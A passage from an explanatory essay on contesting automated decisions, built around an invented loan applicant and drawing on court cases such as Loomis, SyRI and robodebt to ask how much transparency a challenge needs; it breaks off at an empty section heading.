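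### Reviewers who merely confirm the score

The bank may have recorded that a loan officer reviewed Maya's application. If the officer saw "57, below threshold" and clicked "confirm", the record is true even though the review was worthless. A decision with only a token reviewer may also legally count as solely automated.

In some systems, the people who can overrule the software rarely do. From 2014, Polish job offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule it, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), from the digital rights group Panoptykon, reports that they did in about 0.6% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be abused again. The Eticas Foundation found in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases.

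Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, often departed from the recommendations attached to the state's risk scores. Megan Stevenson reports in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that if they had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have gone free immediately without money bail. The judges initially allowed this for only 29%. Judges may find it easier than job-office clerks to disagree with a score because they have more status and independence.

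A departure rate doesn't show whether the departures were right. A perfect reviewer would overrule a system exactly as often as it erred, so the Polish rate would be ideal if the software had sorted more than 99% of people correctly. A tool based on a questionnaire is unlikely to be that accurate. In Kentucky, we can't tell from the rate alone whether the judges were correcting the system's mistakes or introducing new ones.

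Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know that the score was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examines such cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family. Maya's loan officer could not catch either mistake from the number 57 alone, but could catch the threshold mistake by checking the approved policy, and perhaps the debt mistake by phoning Maya.

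A useful record of human review would therefore include what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. The bank could also add some applications with known mistakes to the queue and count how many its officers catch. If they catch 3 in 100, a second review by the same officers would probably not catch a mistake in Maya's application.

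### When another organisation holds the records

So far the bank has held both the policy and the change log. Now suppose the software company runs the model on its own servers, and one of its employees entered the threshold after an email from the bank. The bank has the minutes, which record a threshold of 55, and the company has the log, which records 60. Each set of records looks fine by itself, and Maya's complaint goes to the bank, which doesn't have the log.

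*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot) describes this as a general problem with AI decisions in the EU. The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, because models, data, software and business rules come from different companies. Business software often logs what it sends to and receives from an AI service, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents retrieved or the thresholds applied. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, it may be impossible to establish which configuration was in use when a particular person was refused.

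The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with most of its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. But each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, so a bank that never arranged access to its provider's logs may have little to keep. A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can insist on notice of every change, copies of the logs for disputed decisions, and a way to rerun old cases on the version that decided them.

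Records are harder to connect when a decision involves a chain of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent might handle Maya's application and query a second, run by another company, to find out what she owes. The second consults a credit bureau and returns "9". If the first agent stores only that answer, the bank's log contains a figure with no source. If the second company deletes its logs after a month, the link to the repaid loan is gone before Maya complains.

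*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) considers remedies such as identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, and logs of what agents do. Every agent handling Maya's application would need to attach the same case number to its entries and pass on each figure with its source. However, as the paper notes, detailed logs can expose a great deal about the people whose affairs the agents handle. Several companies Maya has never heard of would hold logs containing her debts, her income and perhaps her letters.

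## What it is to contest a decision

The bank refused Maya because her file includes a loan she has already repaid and an employee entered the wrong threshold. If she points out either mistake and asks the bank to reconsider, she is contesting the decision. Contestability is her ability to do this, herself or through someone else, and to have the bank review the decision and correct it if it is wrong. Writers on AI widely agree that people should have this ability but disagree about what "contestability" covers.

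### Narrow and broad accounts

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. "Revoked" is shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun. The information doesn't have to explain the model. For example, if Maya were told that scores near 60 are unreliable, she could build a case on that. The paper covers individual decisions that went against someone and, for simplicity, only those that were fully automated.

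This definition leaves out the procedure. Suppose the bank sends Maya her file, the formula and the committee's minutes, but nobody at the bank has the power to reopen a refusal. She has all the information she needs and still can't get the decision changed. Huang and Grote accept that a real challenge also needs background conditions such as legal safeguards, but they don't count these as part of contestability. Their definition also makes it almost true by definition that contestability depends on transparency.

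They contrast their account with a much broader one from Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in which contestability protects people against unjust and unaccountable decisions as well as mistaken ones. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes the same group's view that AI systems should be open to human intervention throughout their life, including during design. Under this account, applicants could have objected to the points given for years at an address before the bank scored anyone.

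Marco Almada had argued for something similar, under the name "contestability by design", in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). Almada holds that organisations have to provide for challenges at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in a given decision, according to a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021).

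Broad accounts of contestability include measures that can prevent mistakes, which an appeal would only repair. But they combine so many things that it is hard to tell what a system lacks. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating systems from 0 to 1 on eight properties, including traceability, explainability and how easy it is to lodge a challenge. A bank could gain points for excellent logs even if Maya had nobody to appeal to.

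Other definitions fall between these. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, call contestability "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, say it requires an explanation, a way to challenge the decision and a process for reviewing it. They analysed 65 submissions to a public consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework. Some submitters valued contestability in itself, and others valued it as a means to accountability or fairness. Most assumed that the procedures for challenging human decisions, such as internal reviews, ombudsmen and courts, would also work for AI. The submitters were mainly academics and companies, so the study provides little evidence of what refused applicants want.

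The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) lists contestability separately from transparency and from accountability, which includes human oversight. When an AI system significantly affects a person, community, group or environment, the principles call for a timely process for challenging its "use or outcomes". Lyons and colleagues see a practical advantage in separating contestability from transparency. If contestability were only one way of being transparent, an organisation could give people an explanation and treat the chance to challenge as optional.

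Australia has since simplified its advice to industry. None of the six practices in the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* is named after contestability, but the guidance lists "create contestability channels" among the first actions for organisations. Setting up ways to explain outcomes comes later. A business that follows this order may let people challenge its decisions before it can explain them.

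### Why advice is no answer to a challenge

Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects several definitions, including one that describes it as getting a desired outcome "from a fixed model". A challenge, by contrast, concerns a decision already made. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano have pointed out that recourse also presupposes that this earlier decision was correct.

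Suppose Maya tells the bank that her record is wrong, and it replies, "Pay off 1,500 euros of debt and you will qualify." This advice relies on the figure she disputes, so it doesn't address her claim. If she follows it, her actual debt will fall from 5,000 euros to 3,500, and the bank's figure will fall from 9,000 to 7,500. Her score will rise to exactly 60 and she will get the loan, but she will have paid 1,500 euros to qualify for something she was already entitled to, and her file will still overstate her debt by 4,000.

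If the bank had instead written, "Get your debt down to 7,500 euros," Maya would have noticed that she already owed less than that. Huang and Grote make this point about Aisha, an invented applicant whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A statement about the ratio could reveal the mistake, but nobody can ensure that she gets that statement rather than one about, say, her savings. Huang and Grote suggest that banks instead ask applicants to confirm their records. That would probably have revealed the error about Maya's repaid loan, but not the wrong threshold.

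If the bank was right to refuse someone, recourse is more useful to them than a challenge because it helps them plan. Recourse is less useful to someone who objects to the bank's criteria, because it usually begins after someone else has set the target, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes.

Recourse and contestation also require different information. Recourse advice should mention things a person can change, such as debt, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether things she can't easily change, such as her sex or age, affected the decision. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation, while a challenge is adversarial. The bank may not want Maya to find its mistake, and if it can choose which explanation to send, it can choose one that reveals nothing. Moreira and colleagues nevertheless treat recourse as part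 of contestability. This fits their definition, which includes influence over future decisions, but it obscures the question of whether the bank got the first decision right.

### Justification, oversight and complaint

The bank might also defend its system by showing that the formula predicts default well, makes similar errors for men and women, and uses no forbidden data. Huang and Grote call this justification, and it concerns the use of the model for everyone. Experts have to produce it, and the burden of proof is on the organisation. Even if all of the bank's evidence is sound, Maya's refusal could still be wrong, because a formula that is right about 95% of applicants could be wrong about her.

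Human oversight also differs from contesting a decision, because it doesn't depend on the affected person. A loan officer who rereads Maya's file is overseeing the system even if Maya never hears about it. Maya contests the decision only if she can put her case and get an answer to it. EU data protection law mentions the right to contest separately from the right to human intervention, and Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest cannot be reduced to human intervention or to generic opposition to the outcome.

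A complaint can be about anything, including a rude letter or a long wait, and an apology may settle it. A complaint becomes a challenge to a decision when it gives a reason to think the decision was wrong. A bank's complaints desk can therefore handle challenges if its staff can get a decision changed.

### What a person can contest

Maya could object to her refusal at several levels, and a different kind of evidence would settle each objection.

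| What she contests | What she might say | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "I owe 5,000 euros, not 9,000." | The other lender's records |
| The model's inference | "I moved for a permanent job, so my recent move doesn't make me a risk." | Evidence about how well people who move for such jobs repay |
| The rule or threshold | "Your committee approved 55, not 60," or "You shouldn't penalise people for moving." | The minutes, or an argument about fair lending |
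| The use of AI at all | "A person should decide this, not a formula." | Law, policy or an ethical argument |

A person who challenges an inference accepts the facts and the model's general accuracy. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The pattern is real but doesn't apply to him. He can argue this only because he knows something about both the diet and the disorder.

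Diakopoulos distinguishes explanations, which rest on facts, from justifications, which rest on norms. A bank may explain that it refused an applicant because her debt was too high for her income, then justify that one decision (not the whole system) by citing its policy on responsible lending. She can dispute the explanation by showing that the figures are wrong, or the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending should override the policy. In objecting to the threshold, Maya would only be asking the bank to follow its own rule, although her objection looks like a dispute about norms. Her case is much easier to argue than a claim that the rule is unfair.

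Whether people contest a single decision or the whole system also limits what a successful challenge can change. For about four years, an Australian government system known as robodebt matched welfare payments to tax returns and automatically raised debts against people. Lyons and colleagues recount that the government sent letters pressing recipients to prove they owed nothing, although by law the government had to prove the debt. Some people appealed to a tribunal, which overturned their debts because of faults in the system, but the government kept using it, and many others never appealed. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after lawyers launched a class action.

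Many submissions to the Australian consultation therefore asked that people be able to challenge a system's design as well as its outputs, and that groups or representatives be able to bring these challenges. Groups can also find evidence that no individual has. The bank's threshold was 58 until 3 March, so refused applicants who compared their results with those of others might discover that a score of 58 was enough in February but not in March.

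### From learning of a decision to getting a remedy

Diakopoulos divides an ideal challenge into six stages: a person learns of a harmful decision, gets an explanation, considers whether to object, makes an argument, hears the organisation's reply, and receives a ruling. The process can fail at any stage.

Maya first has to know that the bank has decided, that software played a part and that she can object. *Contestability*, the Australian Government's advice to its own agencies, asks them to give people this information whenever AI "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect, even if the AI only made a recommendation to an official. Without such a notice, someone might assume that an official had weighed the whole case personally.

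Next she asks for the reasons and decides whether a challenge is worth the trouble. Many people stop here. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, or that they expected no reply. Refused borrowers may be more persistent, because a loan usually matters more than a post, but they face the same two obstacles.

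If Maya goes ahead, she sends her evidence and the bank answers it. Diakopoulos cites a study of dozens of real disputes in which organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, blamed their own staff, withheld information or delayed.

Finally, someone has to rule on the dispute. An internal review is quick, and the bank can easily reverse its own decision, but the bank is judging its own case. An ombudsman or court is more independent but often slower, and a court is expensive. Australian agencies' decisions may be open to merits review, where the reviewer decides whether the decision was the right one, and to judicial review, where a court decides whether it was lawful.

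If she wins, the bank might make a new decision, compensate her for having to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, or change the system. If it corrects the threshold, it should also reopen the cases of the other people it wrongly refused. If she loses, she may be able to start again with another body.

### Enough evidence for a review, and enough to overturn

Maya needs less evidence to get the decision reviewed than to get it reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which she meets by showing a serious possibility of error, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability includes only the triggering standard.

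A receipt for the repaid loan should be enough to trigger a review. To overturn the refusal on this ground, she or the reviewer must show that her debt was 5 and that the correct figure would have changed the result. It would have, because her score would have been 65, above the threshold of 60. If the repaid loan had been for only 1,000 euros, her true debt would have been 8 and her score 59. She would still have proved that her file was wrong, but a bank that kept the same threshold would have refused her again.

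The standard for triggering a review has to be the lower one because the organisation often holds the rest of the evidence. Maya can't produce the change log, but if she shows that her score was above the bank's published threshold, a reviewer can open the log to find out what went wrong. If the bank demanded proof before starting a review, it would be asking her for records that only it has.

A very low standard for contesting a decision also has drawbacks. One respondent to the Australian consultation worried that a flurry of objections could hold up decisions and leave people waiting. A bank can check one debt with another lender in minutes, while testing a formula for discrimination may take weeks. So it is reasonable to check a disputed fact whenever someone asks, but to expect some sign of a problem before reviewing the whole model.

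### Why people value contestability

The most practical reason to let people challenge decisions is that they find mistakes the organisation has missed. One challenge can expose an error that affects many other people, as Maya's would if it led someone to check the threshold. Moreira and colleagues suggest that organisations study patterns in the challenges they receive to find weaknesses in a model. These patterns will be incomplete, though, because people with little time, money or knowledge of their rights are less likely to object. For this reason, Lyons and colleagues call contestability a last line of defence, to be used alongside careful design and independent audits.

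A second reason is respect for people's dignity and autonomy. On this view, people should be able to answer a decision that significantly affects their lives, even if it is correct. Maya would have a claim to a hearing even if her file had contained no mistakes. This makes contestability a right and not just a safeguard, so an organisation can't remove it by showing that its error rate is low.

Research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of procedures, offers a third reason. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when the authority explains itself, lets them have their say, and treats them neutrally and with respect. In his best-known study, Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with the police and courts, so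 his findings may not fully apply to a bank's software. Abiri argues that AI systems need to offer a "credible second look", with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective remedies.

Tyler's findings are about whether people accept decisions, not whether the decisions are right. A bank could make its refusals more acceptable by listening politely to every applicant, even if it never changed a decision. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, as reporting that governments have resisted reform by claiming that ordinary appeals are enough to correct any errors. A bank could also correct an error without giving the applicant any say, for example by silently fixing Maya's debt figure and approving her loan.

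## Whether contesting a decision requires transparency

Maya can't point out the bank's mistakes until she knows about them. Cases like hers make it natural to think that contestability depends on transparency. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To contest a decision, a person has to know that someone made it, that AI played a part, and whom to approach.
2. The person has to offer a ground, which is a fact or reason that shows the decision was wrong or improperly made.
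3. Grounds are facts about the data, the system or the process.
4. The organisation that made the decision holds those facts.
5. So a challenge can succeed only if the organisation makes those facts knowable to the person or to someone acting for them.

Every premise has exceptions, and these show which kinds of transparency people can do without.

### Knowing that there is a decision

Maya received a letter of refusal, but a jobseeker may never find out that software withheld an advertisement from her, and a family may never find out that software flagged them for a fraud check. People can't object to a decision they don't know about. The organisation might find and correct the mistake itself, but that doesn't count as someone contesting the decision.

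The rest of the first premise is partly wrong. Maya can send the bank a receipt without knowing that AI played a part, because counting a repaid loan is a mistake whether a formula or a loan officer makes it. She needs to know about the formula only if she objects to it or to the bank's use of one. She does need to know where to send her challenge.

### Challenges that need no ground

Suppose the bank offers every refused applicant a new decision by a person, without requiring a reason for the request. Maya requests one. A loan officer phones her, takes down her income, debts and address again, and gets a score of 65. The bank reverses its refusal, although Maya never learned what was wrong with it.

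This works only because the officer collected the figures again. An officer who merely reread the file would get 57. Neither kind of review would help another applicant who scored 57 on correct figures if the officer applied the same mistaken threshold.

The best-known argument that contestability can replace some transparency relies on human review. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) distinguishes outward from functional transparency. Outward transparency requires only that organisations be honest about why a system was built, what it can do and when someone is dealing with it. Functional transparency concerns how the system works in general or how it reached a particular output, and is often unachievable with machine learning. Walmsley tentatively suggests that, in those cases, the ability to challenge the output may be enough.

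Walmsley describes several ways to make decisions contestable. A person can review the output and treat it as only one piece of evidence. Developers can ask users during design whether the results seem accurate and fair. A system that learns from feedback can also treat a challenge as a sign of error, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener dislikes. Only the review could get Maya her loan, because the other two methods affect the system's design or its later decisions. Walmsley acknowledges that music recommendations are an imperfect model for criminal sentencing, where the state and the defendant want different things.

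Walmsley is right that people can often contest a decision without understanding the model. Even if the bank used a neural network nobody could interpret, Maya could show that her debt was 5, not 9, and an auditor could show that the threshold should have been 55. But someone would still have to see the file and the committee's minutes, because it is much harder to contest a decision without records than without knowing how the model works.

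Maya also would not need to offer a ground if the bank had the burden of proving that its refusal was correct. She could write "I object", and the bank would have to produce her figures, their sources and the approved threshold. If it had lost those records, she would win by default without anyone learning the facts, which is a counterexample to the argument's conclusion.

People who contest a decision don't usually have this advantage. As Huang and Grote observe, the affected person has to detect the error. Reversing the burden would give banks a strong reason to keep good records, but they would also have to defend every correct refusal that someone disputed. And a bank shouldn't have to lend to someone who can't repay just because it lost a file. A better penalty would be to make the bank decide again, using figures it can support.

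### Grounds the organisation does not hold

The affected person often knows the decisive fact. Maya could write to the bank, "I owe 5,000 euros in total, and here are my statements," without knowing what the bank had recorded. A reviewer who compared her letter with the file would find the mistake.

Such a blind challenge is practical when a model uses three features, because Maya can send evidence about all of them, but much less practical when it uses three hundred. She also has to trust the reviewer. If the bank replies that her statements made no difference, she can't tell whether anyone compared them with the file.

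Some grounds for contesting a decision aren't factual. Maya might argue that it is unfair to penalise people for moving house. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Maya can object to the rule without knowing the bank's reason for it, but she needs to know the reason to answer it. For instance, if the bank is worried that people who move miss their payment reminders, she could reply that she pays automatically.

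Outsiders can find grounds to contest a decision by comparing cases, without the system's code or an explanation from the company. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its hiring software rejected older applicants. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, attributes the commission's success to evidence from the software's outputs across many applicants. The commission's complaint described a woman who was turned down, applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

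Walmsley notes that bias against a group is easier to detect than unfairness to one person, because an organisation can usually find a plausible defence of any single decision. US employment law makes use of this. Regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's hiring rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer may have to justify its procedure. In such cases the challenge comes first and forces the organisation to disclose its reasons.

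People can make these comparisons only if they can find one another. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, kept workers from sharing information about the clients who set the tasks. In response, Turkopticon gave workers a place to share reports of bad clients. But comparing cases would not have helped Maya find the error in her debt, because the error affected nobody else.

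### Whether people have a right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a right to explanations even though they can sometimes contest decisions without them. Vredenburgh's reasons are that people need explanations to protect their interest in "informed self-advocacy" and that organisations can provide them without an excessive burden. Informed self-advocacy is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, adapt to their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. It is especially important in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and, for many, lenders.

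People might be able to contest a decision without an explanation if they have evidence of a mistake. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests, without telling him why. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies, however, that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't recognise such evidence. Similarly, an applicant might learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score, but she is unlikely to see that she could dispute this unless she also learns that the employer takes the score as a sign of trustworthiness.

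A simple explanation of a decision may leave out whatever went wrong, while a detailed one is expensive to produce and hard to follow. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations explain their general rules and the reasons for them, and that people have free access to experts. Like welfare caseworkers, these experts would know how the institution works and could spot patterns across many clients.

This proposal would only partly work for Maya. She could tell from the formula and the threshold that she should have passed, but she or an expert would need her file to find the repaid loan. Evidence is more useful than an explanation for finding a factual mistake, though an explanation helps more when someone is disputing a rule.

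Vredenburgh's critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The FTC's study of credit files gives them some support, since people in it found errors by reading their files rather than by receiving explanations. But the study provides little evidence about errors in models, which people can't find by reading their files.

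Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people want explanations that include reasons, and that such explanations may be difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems. Taylor recommends evaluating these systems by their outcomes instead. Such an evaluation could show that a bank wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty, which would help a regulator, but it wouldn't tell a refused applicant whether her own refusal was wrong.

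Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are true and can be independently checked. In open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go, they think meeting both conditions makes the decisions less accurate. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require one in particular cases. Their objection may well apply to choosing a research director, but it hardly applies to Maya's bank, which fixed its criteria in advance and could explain them without changing how it decides.

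### The double-standard objection

Some philosophers think it is unfair to demand that AI be transparent. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* summarises a widely cited argument for this view by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019). They argue that human decision-makers are opaque too, since the reasons people give are often rationalisations of intuitions they can't inspect. We still let people decide, and we accept their stated reasons when we review their decisions. Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that if AI can be at least as transparent as humans are, it is a mistake to ask for more.

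Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous. Human minds work in broadly similar and familiar ways, while AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly. An AI system might discriminate in new ways and give plausible reasons that hide this. This matters for contesting decisions because someone who reviews a loan officer's decision knows to look for haste, favouritism or prejudice, but a model may have relied on a combination of features that nobody would think to ask about.

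AI decisions are in one respect easier to contest than human ones, because an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one input changed. If an algorithm gives someone a score of 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, the investigator can see whether the change raises the score to the threshold. A loan officer cannot repeat a decision with one fact changed and no memory of the original. However, as Stewart points out, lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm.

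So the objection is a good reason to let people challenge a model's decisions even when no one understands its internals, but it doesn't justify the bank withholding files, logs or test results. Organisations keep files on human decisions too, and a model may be easy to test in ways that are impossible with people.

### Three secret systems in court

Houston's school district used to rate teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. A private company produced the scores with a secret formula, and Education Week (2017) reports that neither the teachers nor the district could see how it calculated them or verify the results. The fourth premise was false in this case because the district, which made the decisions, didn't have the facts.

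The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. Nobody could show that a particular score was wrong. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the union's expert could not do so either, despite having more access to the code than a teacher would get.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), the teachers argued that a public employer violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, if it dismisses people on the basis of scores they can't check. The judge rejected their other claims but allowed this one to go to trial. He added that if a secret formula made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to drop the policy, and the company could keep its formula secret.

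The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The AFT, a national teachers' union, said this ended such dismissals in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers won because the system was opaque, and the case never established whether their scores were right.

Eric Loomis made a similar argument and lost. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it had weighted the information about him. He argued that this kept him from checking whether his sentence rested on accurate information.

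In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record used to calculate his COMPAS risk scores. It also noted that the scores were only one consideration in his sentencing and that the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS but required written warnings about its limits. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem.

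Both formulas were secret, so secrecy can't explain why the teachers did better than Loomis. The more likely reason is that a Houston teacher could lose her job over a low score, while the Wisconsin court saw the COMPAS scores as one factor among several. If the sentencing judge was right that the scores made no difference, disclosing the formula wouldn't have shortened Loomis's sentence. But anyone who has seen a score will find it hard to know what they would have decided without it.

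The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records on matters such as taxes, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law did not require the government to tell people it had flagged them, so they might not have known there was anything to contest.

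Civil-rights groups, later joined by a trade union, challenged the law behind SyRI. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life. The two sides disagreed about what kind of model SyRI used, and the court said it couldn't settle the question because the state had disclosed too little. The state had to justify intruding on people's private lives, so its secrecy weakened its case.

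The SyRI ruling shows that organisations can challenge a system even when the people it flags don't know about their own cases. But the organisations knew the system existed because the law authorising it was public. Nobody could learn from the ruling whether the government had wrongly flagged them.

### How often people win without evidence

A few famous cases may be unrepresentative. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had reached a result. Success could mean a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

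| What the challengers could see | Resolved cases | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and either the logic or comparable cases | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Outputs or overall patterns, but not the inputs or the logic | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Nothing useful | 11 | 1 | 9% |

All six failures in the top row were claims against online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, shields from much liability for what their users post. The others in that row all succeeded. So challengers who knew only the outputs or overall patterns did about as well in court as those who knew much more. This supports Walmsley's view that people can contest decisions without knowing how a system works.

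The low success rate without evidence is harder to interpret. Stewart says it almost certainly reflects selection, since people with evidence are more likely to bring strong cases. The group is also small, and another 17 cases without evidence were still undecided. One researcher did all the coding. In borderline cases, the researcher counted access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, but being able to make such a claim itself strengthens a case. Some of these challengers had worked out the pattern themselves, so the figures concern the value of evidence rather than the value of disclosure.

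### When people can see the fault and still lose

The main fault in Australia's robodebt scheme was easy to see once people knew the method. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the benefits the person had received. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was 26,000 dollars, so the system would assign them 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. The government could then conclude that they had claimed too much.

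Vredenburgh uses this case to show that knowing a general rule can be enough to correct an individual mistake. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, some people used it to dispute their debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. But they often had to find payslips from years earlier, and many others paid.

The public could not see that the scheme was legally doubtful. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the tribunal didn't publish the rulings and the government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered them. A royal commission later found that officials had received legal advice against the method in 2014, before the scheme began. A legal aid service represented Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded in her case that averaged income alone couldn't establish her debt. Her lawyers didn't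 need to examine the software because the government had to prove the debt.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that seeing a system doesn't give people power over it. As Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise them, calls for transparency wrongly assume that a system stays still while people examine it, and that they wield power instead of being subject to it. Under Robodebt, for example, a welfare recipient could understand exactly why averaging was wrong and still have a debt until someone with authority cancelled it.

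The law may also fail to recognise a harm that everyone can see, as in the six claims against platforms. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) make this point in *AI Transparency* and add that selective disclosure can give people a false sense of security. For example, a bank that publishes its formula but not its error rates might persuade applicants that they need no further information.

Visibility can give people some power, though Ananny and Crawford are right that it is not enough. It helped the rejected applicant to iTutorGroup and some of the people with robodebts, because a regulator or tribunal was able to act on what they had found.

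### Which transparency a challenge needs

The argument's original conclusion is false, because people can win a challenge through a fresh decision, a comparison of cases, or the organisation's failure to justify what it did. But unless the organisation loses by default, someone with the power to change the decision has to learn the facts that show it was wrong. Those facts need not include how the model works, and the person who brought the challenge need not know them.

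| What someone needs to know | Who needs to know it | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| That there is a decision, and where to challenge it | The affected person or a representative | Nothing, for a challenge to a single decision |
| The figures on the person's file | The affected person, or a reviewer who has the correct figures | A fresh decision based on new figures |
| The rule or threshold, and who approved it | A reviewer or representative | Sometimes a comparison of many cases |
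| The reasons for the rule | Anyone who objects to the rule | A duty on the organisation to justify it to a reviewer |
| How the model works | In most cases, nobody | Tests with changed inputs, or a fresh decision without the model |

The last row has exceptions. If Maya's objection were that the model misjudges people who move for permanent jobs, a fresh decision might get her the loan, but it wouldn't show that the model was at fault. An expert would have to test whether the model's scores for such people match how often they repay. If the tests found a bias but not its cause, someone might need to study the model's internals to fix it.

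Who receives the information also matters. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (de Laat, 2018) concludes that, at least for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency. An inspector could find the bank's wrong threshold without Maya's help, but to find the error about her repaid loan, either she has to see her file or someone has to ask her about her debts.

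Even complete transparency about the data, system and process would make a successful challenge possible but would not guarantee it. Stewart points out that people may still have nowhere to take a challenge, reviewers may have no clear standard for judging it, and a successful challenge may not lead to a correction.

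## Which information can overturn a decision

A reviewer who has all the relevant facts still needs a standard for judging whether the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has reason to reverse a refusal once it learns that the applicant would probably repay. The paper leaves aside objections to the standards themselves, such as the claim that a threshold is too strict.

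### What makes a decision wrong

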